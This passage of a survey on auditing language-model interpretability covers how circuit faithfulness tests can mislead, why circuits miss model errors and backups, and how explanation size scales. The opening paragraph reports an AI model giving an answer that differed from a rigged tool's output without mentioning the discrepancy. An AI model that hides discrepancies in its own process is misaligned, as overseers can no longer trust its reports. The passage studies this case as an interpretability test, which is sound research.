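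The descriptions are most useful as a source of hypotheses. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 used a tool rigged to return 492 for a sum, but reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it used the tool. The researchers then computed an attribution graph, in which "ends in 91" features were active on the original question and outweighed an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output. This evidence supported the explanation and did not depend on the verbalizer, although the graph's feature labels could be wrong in the same way as the one for "6 + 9".

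## Testing what a short explanation leaves out

An auditor who receives a short explanation has to find out what it leaves out. Researchers have developed most of the tests for this on circuits, because they can run a circuit on its own by ablating the rest of the model, and they have tried many of these tests on IOI. The easiest tests need only the circuit and more prompts of the kind used to find it. Others need reworded prompts, rival circuits or a search through the rest of the model.

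### Changing the ablation

Testing a circuit means replacing the activity of the parts outside it, and the choice of replacement affects the score. Mean ablation uses average activity over similar prompts. Resample ablation, which some papers call interchange ablation, uses activity from one other prompt. Optimal ablation uses constants trained to keep the circuit's output as close as possible to the model's.

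Li Zhang, Chuqin Geng and colleagues compared all three in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. They measured faithfulness as

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the right answer's average lead over its rival, C is the circuit, M is the full model and ∅ is an empty circuit. A circuit with a score of 1 does exactly as well as the model. The 26-head IOI circuit scored 0.956 under mean ablation, 0.906 under optimal ablation and 0.644 under resampling. An auditor with a pass mark of 0.9 would accept it twice and reject it once.

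Mean ablation is sometimes a harder test than resampling. One of their circuits for another task scored 0.729 under mean ablation and 0.918 under resampling. In a more extreme case from *Circuit Condensation* (2026), circuits found with interchange ablation in two models scored 0.00 under mean ablation, though a circuit for the same task in a third model scored 0.92. Circuits that still scored well under a different ablation generally kept most of the model, so the choice of ablation probably matters most for the shortest explanations.

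Gao and colleagues used mean ablation for their small bracket-counting circuit and others like it. They acknowledge mean ablation is weaker than causal scrubbing, a test that swaps in activity from other inputs wherever the explanation implies the swap should make no difference. In early results, even part of that test was much harder to pass. They still preferred mean ablation to swapping in activity from a single counterfactual prompt, because mean ablation leads to much more complete circuits.

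An auditor also needs to know exactly which connections the researchers left active. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, so the circuit's score includes the effect of connections it is supposed to omit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy up to 85 percentage points lower when only the selected edges are kept. A good score under two kinds of ablation, with only the selected edges active, is much stronger evidence than a higher score under one.

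### Checking the model's mistakes

Even then, faithfulness is an average over prompts that the model mostly gets right. Zhang, Geng and colleagues therefore split the prompts by whether the full model answered correctly, and measured how often the circuit matched the model's answer in each group. When the model was wrong, the circuit matched only if it gave the same wrong answer.

They tested GPT-2 small on IOI and a four-layer model on the docstring task, which is to predict the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. They also tested larger models in six settings from the MIB benchmark, five with multiple-choice science questions and one with subtraction. For IOI, they found 884 errors among 100,000 test prompts and scored each circuit on all the errors and 10,000 of the successes.

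The study covered the manually identified IOI circuit and three automated methods for finding circuits. ACDC removes an edge if doing so barely changes the output, EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge, and Edge Pruning trains a gate on each edge.

| IOI circuit | Size | Faithfulness, mean ablation | Faithfulness, resampling | Agreement when the model is right, mean ablation | Agreement when the model is wrong, mean ablation |
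|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Edge Pruning | About 260 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 99.1% | 41.7% |

The IOI task has only two names to choose from, so choosing at random would match about half of the model's errors. The manual circuit matches 15% of them and gives the right name on the other 85%. The objectives of all three automated methods rewarded matching the model's whole output, right or wrong, so a preference for correct answers cannot explain the gap.

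Overall agreement hides the problem almost completely. If the model errs on 0.87% of prompts, a circuit that matches 99.5% of its successes and 14% of its errors agrees with it on

0.9913 × 99.5% + 0.0087 × 14% ≈ 98.8%

of all prompts, just short of the 99.1% for a rule that always picks the right name.

Circuits miss a model's errors only partly because errors are rare. On one set of science questions, Gemma-2-2B was wrong on 38% of the examples used to find its circuit, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones. When researchers gave errors half the total weight in an ACDC search for an IOI circuit, agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on successes. One docstring circuit, however, matched errors more often than successes, at 69.4% and 65.6%.

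Small margins are another possible explanation. A model often makes mistakes when its top answer barely leads the alternatives, and a slight difference between circuit and model can then change the answer. To control for this, the researchers paired each error with a success where the model's top answer had almost the same lead.

| Setting | Gap before matching | Successes matched by the circuit, paired prompts | Errors matched by the circuit, paired prompts | Gap after matching |
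|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, manual circuit, mean ablation | 84.3 points | 94.9% | 14.8% | 80.1 points |
| IOI, manual circuit, resampling | 50.5 points | 71.3% | 40.0% | 31.3 points |
| IOI, EAP-IG, mean ablation | 57.4 points | 81.9% | 42.4% | 39.5 points |

Margins therefore account for very little of the manual circuit's gap under mean ablation, but for about a third of the gap in the other two rows. They account for more of the gap on some of the science questions. In one setting with Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit matched 80.0% of all successes but only 46.7% of the paired ones, which is lower than the 54.9% it matched on errors.

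### Recovering the missing errors

To find what the manual IOI circuit had left out, the researchers then searched 3,574 possible additions, each a single attention head at one position in the prompt. They used gradients to identify promising additions and kept those that reproduced more of the model's errors without losing many successes. The final version added 63 nodes to the original 26, more than tripling the circuit's size.

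On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 errors, the extra nodes raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on successes from 99.3% to 98.9%. The larger circuit matched 137 more errors but 106 fewer successes, a net gain of 31 prompts, or about 0.1% of the total. An auditor who looked only at overall agreement would therefore have seen no reason to add the nodes.

A circuit can also match more of the model's errors just by making more mistakes. To check this, the researchers shifted the original circuit's output towards the wrong name until it matched as many successes as the larger circuit. The shifted circuit reproduced only 20.4% of the errors, and random additions of similar structure reproduced 17.3% to 41.3%. These comparisons are necessary because some other remedies, such as choosing ablation values from prompts the model gets wrong, did no better than a simple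 shift.

The added heads also revealed a mechanism behind some of the model's errors. Given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model wrongly answers "Courtney". Some heads in the original circuit normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. The 26-head explanation gave the object no role, but the added heads bring in information about it, here the bone, which can interfere with that steering. When the researchers replaced this information with what the same heads read from "snack", the circuit gave the right name on 107 of the 137 newly matched errors.

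This is one circuit on one task, and a quarter of the errors remain unexplained. But the short circuit describes how the model succeeds, so an auditor who wants to know how it fails needs the part that was left out. Attribution graphs each cover only one prompt, so the equivalent check is to compute some of them on prompts that the model gets wrong.

### Rewording the task

The next test changes the prompts but keeps the task the same. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 versions of four tasks, with changes such as adding a third person to IOI or turning active sentences into passive ones. They found a separate circuit for each version in up to three models and tested it on other versions of the same task. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it scored worse on another version than that version's own circuit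 did, by more than the noise in the scores.

Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. For IOI, only 3 of 21 pairs transferred in both directions. Some of the failures counted here were small, but others were very large. For example, one task gives the model a prompt that lists which object is in which box and asks it to name the object in a given box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

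Using a wider mixture of prompts to find a circuit can hide the problem instead of fixing it. Rai and colleagues looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using an equal mix of box-task and addition prompts.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit was largely two mechanisms in one list. It shared 15% of its edges with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the box circuit, and 28% with both. Yet it looks like a good general explanation, and its faithfulness score did not reveal the mixture.

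The same could happen within a single safety-relevant task. A circuit for refusing harmful requests might combine one mechanism for questions about weapons with another for questions about drugs, and a reader who took it for a single mechanism would expect refusals on both topics to fail together. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which edges matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. An auditor can more simply report faithfulness separately for each phrasing instead of averaging.

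### Comparing examples and tasks

A description of how a model does a task should hold for most examples of the task, and it should not describe every other task equally well. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call these properties consistency and specificity. They studied six tasks in five models, with 1,000 examples of each task. For each example, they selected the most important 10% of the model's parts. They defined the task's circuit as the parts selected in at least half of the examples.

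To measure consistency, they calculated how much of each example's circuit also belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they ablated the task's own circuit and then the circuits of the other tasks, and compared the damage. With EAP-IG, the results depended heavily on the size of the parts:

| Parts | Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
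|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and blocks recur reliably, but they consist mostly of components that the model needs for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. If a behaviour disappears when researchers ablate its circuit, an auditor therefore can't conclude that the circuit is specific to that behaviour, because ablating the circuit for another task, such as addition, might have the same effect.

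Neuron circuits have the opposite weakness. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of dictionary features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. Generalizing from one attribution graph is therefore risky, because many of its features may play no part on the next prompt. The low consistency fits the earlier evidence that a dictionary splits an idea such as "say 'during'" into several narrow features. Grouping the features may restore some consistency, but the auditor would have to test the groups on new prompts to confirm this.

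Li and Subramani also tried a second method of scoring the parts. For heads and blocks, its circuits overlapped with those from EAP-IG by only 0.23 on a scale from 0 (no parts in common) to 1 (identical). Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuits more than changing the task did.

### Looking for rival circuits

Two auditors may find different circuits because more than one circuit passes the test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. The input is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces every output, and so does one containing only B. Requiring the smallest circuit doesn't single one out, since both have one node, and testing every possible subset wouldn't either.

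Intervening on a node distinguishes the circuits that contain only A or only B from the full circuit, which contains both. If X is 1 and someone sets A to 0, the model still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit containing only A outputs 0. Only the full circuit predicts the result of every such intervention.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in trained networks small enough for them to check every candidate. In one network that computed whether two inputs differ, many circuits reproduced the output perfectly, and a single circuit could support several incompatible accounts of what its neurons computed. Different algorithms could also score perfectly on the interchange intervention test, so interventions did not always narrow the candidates to one.

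In language models, differences between circuits are harder to interpret. Bayat Makou and colleagues found 75 circuits in five models for copying a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. They varied only how common the words were. In the largest model, two circuits found with equally common words had an overlap of 0.385. But edges that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range improved accuracy on other ranges by 81% to 97% as much as they did on that range. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. They conclude that the circuits were different samples from one mechanism.

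Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the analysis instead of the prompts and reached a more worrying result. The paper starts from the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems, which is of little use if a second analyst would have written incompatible documentation. Mahale analysed IOI in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour happens and how spread out it is.

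About half the combinations produced a circuit that met the study's threshold. Pairs of these circuits led to different statements 73.2% of the time, and the median pair shared 4% of its edges. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the circuits, was that the behaviour occurs in the early layers, and the second most common, from 28.5%, was that it occurs in the late layers. Using the same evaluation metric throughout reduced disagreement only to 59.4%.

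These figures probably overstate how often careful auditors would disagree. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and at the least accurate sizes, the right name was chosen barely more than half the time. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, disagreement fell to 27.1%, which is still too high for evidence meant to settle where a behaviour comes from.

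Mahale also found that the circuits were not interchangeable. At every size, they agreed on individual prompts hardly more often than chance would predict from their overall accuracy. Even circuits with 95% accuracy made their few mistakes on different prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly compared accuracy, on a task that four of their five models nearly always get right, so their data contain few errors that could reveal such differences. An auditor with two circuits should therefore test each on the other's prompts and compare their mistakes, because overlap alone doesn't show whether they describe the same mechanism.

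Some of the variation comes from sampling. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) confirms that EAP-IG finds noticeably different circuits when researchers draw a new set of prompts from the same source, and offers a variant that is usually more stable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) explains why the differences can be large. A part's importance varies from prompt to prompt even when researchers measure it exactly, so a small change in the average can move the part across the cut-off for keeping it. For image models, *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports a procedure whose circuits overlapped by an average of 0.973 across random seeds. This stability is useful, but a method could also be stable because it misses the same thing every time.

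### Searching for backups

A short explanation is likely to miss backup components. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe three ways components can combine. In an AND arrangement, the next component needs all of its inputs, in an OR arrangement any one is enough, and in an ADDER arrangement each input adds its own share. Researchers can tell these arrangements apart by ablating one component in a normal run and, separately, restoring one component in a run where everything is ablated.

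| Arrangement | Ablate one part of a normal run | Restore one part of an ablated run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Large effect | Little effect |
| OR | Little effect | Large effect |
| ADDER | Some effect | Some effect |

Most methods use only the first kind of intervention and so tend to miss OR arrangements. If two paths do the same job, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other, which now matters, so testing in a different order would give a different circuit. A method that scores every edge in the intact model may give both paths a score near zero and drop them both. Chen, Zhu and colleagues found that such a method varied less between runs than ACDC did, so a circuit can be stable but incomplete.

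They recommend using both interventions. In GPT-2 small, removing circuits found with both hurt performance on three tasks more than removing circuits of the same size found by ablation alone. In the IOI circuit, OR arrangements almost always joined heads with the same function, as expected if the heads are backups for each other. The method still changes one part at a time, so it can't identify arrangements such as "one or the other but not both".

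Another approach is to remove the known mechanism and see what becomes important. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three main name movers from the IOI circuit. The right name's lead fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the eight known backups roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. The researchers then scored every other head u by

growth(u) = effect of ablating u after the removal − effect of ablating u before it.

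Growth is close to zero both for an irrelevant head, which has little effect either time, and for a head that always mattered, which has a large effect both times. Only a head whose effect has increased scores highly. If one picks a known backup and another head at random, this score ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

Adding the eight highest-scoring heads made the circuit respond to the removal more like the full model. The difference between their responses fell from 0.47 to 0.24, slightly less than the 0.30 for the published circuit with its known backups. The search takes little compute, only two extra ablations per head.

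The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied case. Across twelve tests on four mechanisms, the score's rank correlation with how much each head repaired the damage averaged only 0.12. The auditor also has to know the main mechanism before looking for its backups. The auditor can then remove any backups found too and repeat the search until the behaviour stops, but this covers only the prompts tested, and ruling out a backup on every input would take a proof.

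Researchers also disagree about what these heads do in the intact model. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent repair comes from counterweights, parts that already oppose the main mechanism. Removing the mechanism also removes some of this opposition, so the output falls less than expected. On this view, an auditor could find the relevant heads without removing anything.

### What to report with a shortened explanation

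Someone who relies on a shortened explanation should be able to find the following beside it:

- its size, the kind of part counted, and anything outside it that the researchers left running;
- its faithfulness under at least two kinds of ablation, with only the listed edges active;
- its agreement with the model on successes and on errors, with the number of prompts in each group and a comparison at equal margins;
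- its score on each rewording of the task, including the ones on which it failed;
- how often its parts recur across examples, and how much damage ablating it does to unrelated tasks;
- how many other settings and samples of prompts the researchers tried, and what share of them supported the same claim;
- how much of the behaviour survived when they removed the explanation's parts from the full model, and which other parts then became important.

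## How explanation size grows with the task, the model and the accuracy required

One published IOI circuit for GPT-2 small has 26 heads, and another has 6,498 edges. Heads and edges are different units, so these counts can't be used to compare how much there is to read in each circuit. An auditor has to decide what to count before asking what makes an explanation grow.

### Nodes, edges and bits

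Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe three measures of an explanation's simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities it mentions, such as nodes or edges. Conciseness is its description length, the number of bits it takes to write down. Complexity is the length of the shortest program that could generate it. No procedure can calculate this length for every explanation.

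Counting the entities in an explanation is easy, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that it treats a very complex object and a very simple one as equal. By that count, the smallest explanation of any behaviour is a single node labelled "the model". Measuring size in bits avoids this problem because a complex part takes more bits to describe.

Picking one item from a list of N takes log₂ N bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to single the item out. For a dictionary of 30 million features, the size of the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, that is about 25 bits. Naming 55 features therefore takes some 1,370 bits, or about 1,120 if their order doesn't matter. The rest of the explanation usually takes more:

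| What the explanation specifies | Assumption | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Which features it includes | 55 out of 30 million | 1,370 |
| Which features are connected | One yes or no for each of 1,485 pairs | 1,485 |
| How active each feature is | 7 bits each | 385 |
| Labels | 15 characters each, at 8 bits per character | 6,600 |
| The dictionary | 1,000 one-byte numbers per feature | 240 billion |

Without the dictionary, the total is about 9,800 bits, and the feature names take up a seventh of that. In larger graphs, the connections soon take far more bits than the names. With 400 features and 20,000 connections, the names take about 10,000 bits and the list of connections about 65,000.

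Whether to count the dictionary as part of the explanation depends on what the reader already has. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define description length relative to background knowledge, and an auditor who already has the dictionary needs only the graph. But a graph of 55 features is short only if the dictionary's 30 million definitions are not counted.

A short explanation may also be wrong. The principle of minimum description length deals with this by choosing the explanation E that minimizes

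L(E) + L(data given E),

where L(E) is the length of the explanation and the other term is the number of bits it takes to correct its mistakes. Leaving out a part is worthwhile only if it saves more bits than the extra corrections cost.

*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies this principle to dictionaries. If k of D features are active and each one's activity takes B bits to record, describing them takes at most k(B + log₂ D) bits. For GPT-2, this comes to 1,405 bits per token, against 5,376 for writing out all 768 numbers in the model's internal state. This comparison overstates the saving, because the dictionary reproduces that state only approximately. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the researchers therefore compared dictionaries with the same reconstruction error. Descriptions were shortest at intermediate sparsity, since using fewer features at a time generally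 requires a larger dictionary, and each feature then needs more bits to identify.

Researchers rarely report the size of an explanation in bits, so most evidence about size is counts of heads, nodes or edges. These counts are comparable only if they are of the same kind of part at the same stage of the analysis. In *DifFRACT*, graphs for text features had fewer raw edges on average than graphs for image features (1.5 million against 1.8 million), but more than twice as many after pruning (55,400 against 20,700).

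### Why one accuracy target can mislead

The clearest measurements of explanation size against accuracy come from *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, a September 2026 study of two versions of GPT-2 small. Both versions started from the same trained model and continued training on the same billion tokens, one normally and the other partly on adversarial inputs. These inputs are made by slightly shifting the model's representation of each token in a direction that increases the model's errors. Both versions still get more than 99% of IOI prompts right.

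The standard model is the one whose IOI circuit needs 4,000 edges for 90% faithfulness and 16,000 for 95%. The adversarially trained model's circuit needs only 1,000 and 2,000. The full curves are less tidy:

| Edges kept | Faithfulness, standard model | Faithfulness, adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
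| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Which model has the smaller circuit depends on the accuracy required. At 70%, the standard model needs 512 edges and the adversarially trained model needs 1,000. At 85% they tie, and at 90% the adversarially trained model needs a quarter as many edges as the standard model. The standard model has the larger area under the curve, 0.87 against 0.60, because this measure gives a lot of weight to small circuits that reproduce the behaviour badly.

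The standard model's curve is also nearly flat between 1,000 and 8,000 edges, where faithfulness rises by four points. In this range, a small change in the target greatly changes the reported size. Lowering the target from 90% to 87% would cut the size from 4,000 edges to 1,000, and raising it to 92% would increase the size to 16,000.

Adding edges does not always increase faithfulness. The adversarially trained model's circuit reaches 0.97 with 2,000 edges but drops to 0.92 with 4,000, perhaps because some of the added edges work against the right answer. The published sizes are the smallest tested that reach each target. If the auditor instead requires faithfulness to stay above 95% at every larger size tested, the adversarially trained model needs 8,000 edges and its advantage shrinks from eightfold to twofold.

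The advantage at 90% and 95% seems real. It held for all four adversarially trained models that passed the study's checks, and for another pair of models trained on different text. But the standard model in that pair reached 95% with 8,000 edges instead of 16,000, so the choice of training text alone can move the result by a whole step of the grid. These results cover only one task in one small model.

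Features show a similar long tail. In a dictionary for one layer of the standard model, 48 features account for half of the total measured effect on IOI, 193 for 80%, and 343 for 90%. Going from 80% to 90% takes 150 more features, about three times as many as the first 50% takes.

### How few measurements vary the task

The ideal experiment would make a task harder one step at a time, for example by adding digits, reasoning steps or levels of nesting, and measure the explanation's size at the same faithfulness each time. Few experiments do this. Experiments that vary difficulty often measure something other than size, and those that measure size often compare unrelated tasks or let faithfulness vary.

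The study of the two GPT-2 models also measured a task about comparing years. In the standard model, the year task first reaches 90% faithfulness with 256 edges, while IOI needs 4,000. At 95%, the year task needs 8,000 edges and IOI needs 16,000. The explanation for IOI therefore looks about sixteen times as large as the one for the year task at the 90% target, but twice as large at 95%.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that in a copying task, circuits for rarer words were slightly larger in the four larger models. In Pythia-410M, for example, these circuits contained 4.9% of the model's edges, compared with 4.1% for the most common words. The researchers did not find this pattern in a subject-verb agreement task, so it may be specific to copying.

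In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) varied task difficulty most systematically, using addition in Gemma-2-2B. The two numbers each had one to eight digits, giving 64 versions of the task. For each version, Sun scored every edge by how much ablating it hurt performance, then compared the edge rankings between versions.

If the model used one method throughout, the rankings should have been similar, but with a required correlation of 0.6 they fell into about five families, such as those for sums of equally long numbers and those for sums where the first number is longer. Swapping the lengths of the two numbers also sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, although their order does not affect the sum.

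Sun did not measure each circuit's size, but the number of families also affects the size of an explanation, because a reader may need a separate account of each family. The count of five depends on the correlation required. At 0.4 there is a single family, and most of the splitting happens between 0.58 and 0.79, so a slightly stricter standard would give many more.

### Addition, facts and the structure of a task

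Addition shows why harder tasks don't necessarily need longer explanations. A table of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries. Each answer is one of 199 numbers, so the table takes about 76,000 bits. A table of sums of single digits has 100 entries and takes about 425 bits. The smaller table and a rule for carrying are enough to work out every answer in the larger one. To add 36 and 59, one looks up 6 + 9 = 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then looks up 3 + 5 = 8 and adds the carried 1 to get 9, so the answer is 95.

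The saving grows quickly with the number of digits. Five-digit addition has 10 billion possible questions, but a few operations on pairs of digits and carries are enough to answer them (*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, 2026). The table of digit pairs has 100 entries however long the numbers are.

Description length also shows when an explanation has been cut too much. Dropping the carry rule makes the explanation shorter, but its answer is 10 too small for 4,500 of the 10,000 two-digit sums. Listing those exceptions would take about 10,000 bits, whereas the carry rule corrects them all in one sentence.

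A short method for the task helps an auditor only if the model uses it. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) finds an explicit representation of the carry in a small model trained on multiplication, and contrasts this model with large pretrained models, whose training data did not require them to learn a systematic carry. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits, and finds that the circuits for addition and subtraction are largely distinct. A digit-by-digit explanation of both operations would therefore be considerably longer than one of addition alone.

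Two models that add correctly can use attention differently. In a toy experiment from *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), an ordinary model solved two-digit sums with widely dispersed attention. A model trained to use few attention connections attended first to the corresponding digits and then to the carry, if there was one.

One mechanism sometimes serves many tasks, which shortens the explanation of each. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B reuses the same base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and 24-hour times. The mechanism represents numbers on several circles with periods from 2 to 100. A circle with a period of 10 can show that the answer ends in 5 but cannot distinguish 85 from 95, so the model needs several circles to determine the answer. The addition circuit therefore consists of several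 parallel computations, and counting it as one part understates how much there is to check.

Explanations of unrelated facts can't be shortened this way. Suppose a model has memorized 1,000 facts, each with one of 1,000 equally likely answers. Recording them takes about 10,000 bits, and twice as many facts take twice as many bits. No explanation can be shorter on average, because n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities. Real facts are often partly related. The rule that Spanish is an official language in South American countries covers nine of the twelve, so only three exceptions need listing. But the name Texas doesn't imply that its capital is Austin, so that fact has to be recorded separately.

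An explanation of how a model looks up facts can be short, since the same attention heads may retrieve thousands of them. That explanation may be enough for an auditor checking whether the model reasons through an intermediate step. But an auditor checking whether the model has memorized instructions for making a weapon needs to know which facts it stores, and a description of the lookup mechanism doesn't reveal that.

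### Do larger models need larger explanations?

Feature graphs tend to be larger for larger models. Claude 3.5 Haiku had nearly three times as many active features per token as the 18-layer research model, which gives about seven times as many pairs of features for prompts of the same length. But the two models had different dictionaries, so the difference may not come entirely from the models.

For circuits, the number of parameters is a poor guide. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for copying circuits in five Pythia models, a family of open models that differ in size:

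| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Possible edges | Average edges in circuit | Distance from the full model's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 8 | 1,324 | About 410 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 11,467 | About 1,410 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 80,581 | About 3,550 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 10,009 | About 910 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 80,581 | About 2,260 | 0.50 |

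The circuit in the 1B model has fewer edges than the one in the 160M model, mainly because the larger model has fewer heads and so fewer possible edges. But each of its heads works with 256 numbers per token, compared with 64 in the 160M model, so one edge may carry much more information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this weakness of counting entities.

The circuits also differed in accuracy. The distances in the last column, where 0 would be a perfect match, come from the circuits that the researchers used to set their pruning thresholds. The two largest models have the least accurate circuits, which may partly explain why their circuits look small. Moving to a neighbouring threshold changes a circuit's size by a factor of two to three, more than the difference between the 410M and 1.4B models. The table therefore doesn't establish whether explanations grow or shrink with the number of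 parameters.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that the design of a model's attention matters more than its size. In standard attention, each head has its own keys, which determine where it attends, and its own values, which are the information it copies. In grouped-query attention, several heads share keys and values to save memory. In Qwen2.5-7B, 28 heads share four sets. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The comparison counted how many heads had to be ablated, starting with the most damaging, to destroy 80% of the performance on a task.

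| Task | Pythia (160M, 1.4B, 6.9B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Copying from a repeated sequence | Over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Recalling facts that all three models in the family know | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

The smallest Pythia model cannot do the copying task, so its first entry in that row means little. For fact recall in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the paper reports one head in its table but eight in its text. Still, neither family shows a steady increase with size, and the differences between the families are large. Since many current models share keys and values in this way, Venkatesh suggests that large deployed models may be easier to study than people assume.

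The main limitation is that the number of heads it takes to break a behaviour does not measure the size of its explanation, because removing one head can break a behaviour that depends on many other components. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the head that matters most is in the first attention layer for both IOI and fact recall, so the models may need it for almost every task. Venkatesh found that ablating a random head from a middle layer did no damage on IOI, but that does not show whether the important head is specific to the task. The important head also cannot plausibly contain the 230 facts in the test, which are probably stored largely in the MLP layers.

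The counts may not be comparable between designs either. Venkatesh attributes the concentration to the fact that removing one shared set of values disrupts every head that uses it, six or seven heads in the Qwen2.5 models. If so, one ablation removes more of a Qwen2.5 model than of a Pythia model. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data and methods, so isolating the effect of attention would take two models that differ only in attention.

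The choice of facts can matter as much as the choice of model. Disrupting Pythia-6.9B's recall took 93 ablations when the test used only facts that every model in the family knows, but four when it used all the facts that Pythia-6.9B knows.

Even if a new model needs an explanation of the same size, it may need a different one. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that models with around a billion parameters carry out IOI with different heads and even different types of attention pattern. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a circuit found in one model applies to another of similar size.

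### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

All these measurements depend on a search for small circuits, which may miss the smallest one. A network with only 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible subsets of neurons, far too many to test. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether any method could always avoid an exhaustive search. They studied multilayer perceptrons, the kind of network found in a transformer's MLP layers.

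Their local problem is to find a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the network's output on one input, which they prove is NP-complete. A proposed circuit can be checked quickly by running it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. In the global problem, the circuit must match the network on every possible input. This problem belongs to a class that researchers believe is even harder, because even checking one candidate means ruling out a disagreement on any input.

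Finding the smallest circuit is hard even when the network is shallow or the requested circuit is small. A network of 1,000 neurons has about 8 trillion possible five-neuron circuits. Under standard assumptions, there is also no fast method that guarantees a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one arbitrarily close to the smallest size in percentage terms.

Adolfi and colleagues also identify an easier goal, which is to find what they call a quasi-minimal circuit. Such a circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be essential, though the others may be unnecessary. One way to find one is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before the change still reproduces the output, and the last neuron removed is essential to it. This takes at most as many steps as there are neurons. Adolfi and colleagues think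 ACDC, which removes edges in a similar way, succeeds because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. That would also explain why ACDC's circuits often contain unnecessary parts and vary with its settings.

Checking for backups is hard for a similar reason. To show that a behaviour survives the removal of any few neurons from a set of possible backups, one may have to test every combination. This is feasible if the set is small. The IOI circuit has eight possible backups, so there are only 256 combinations.

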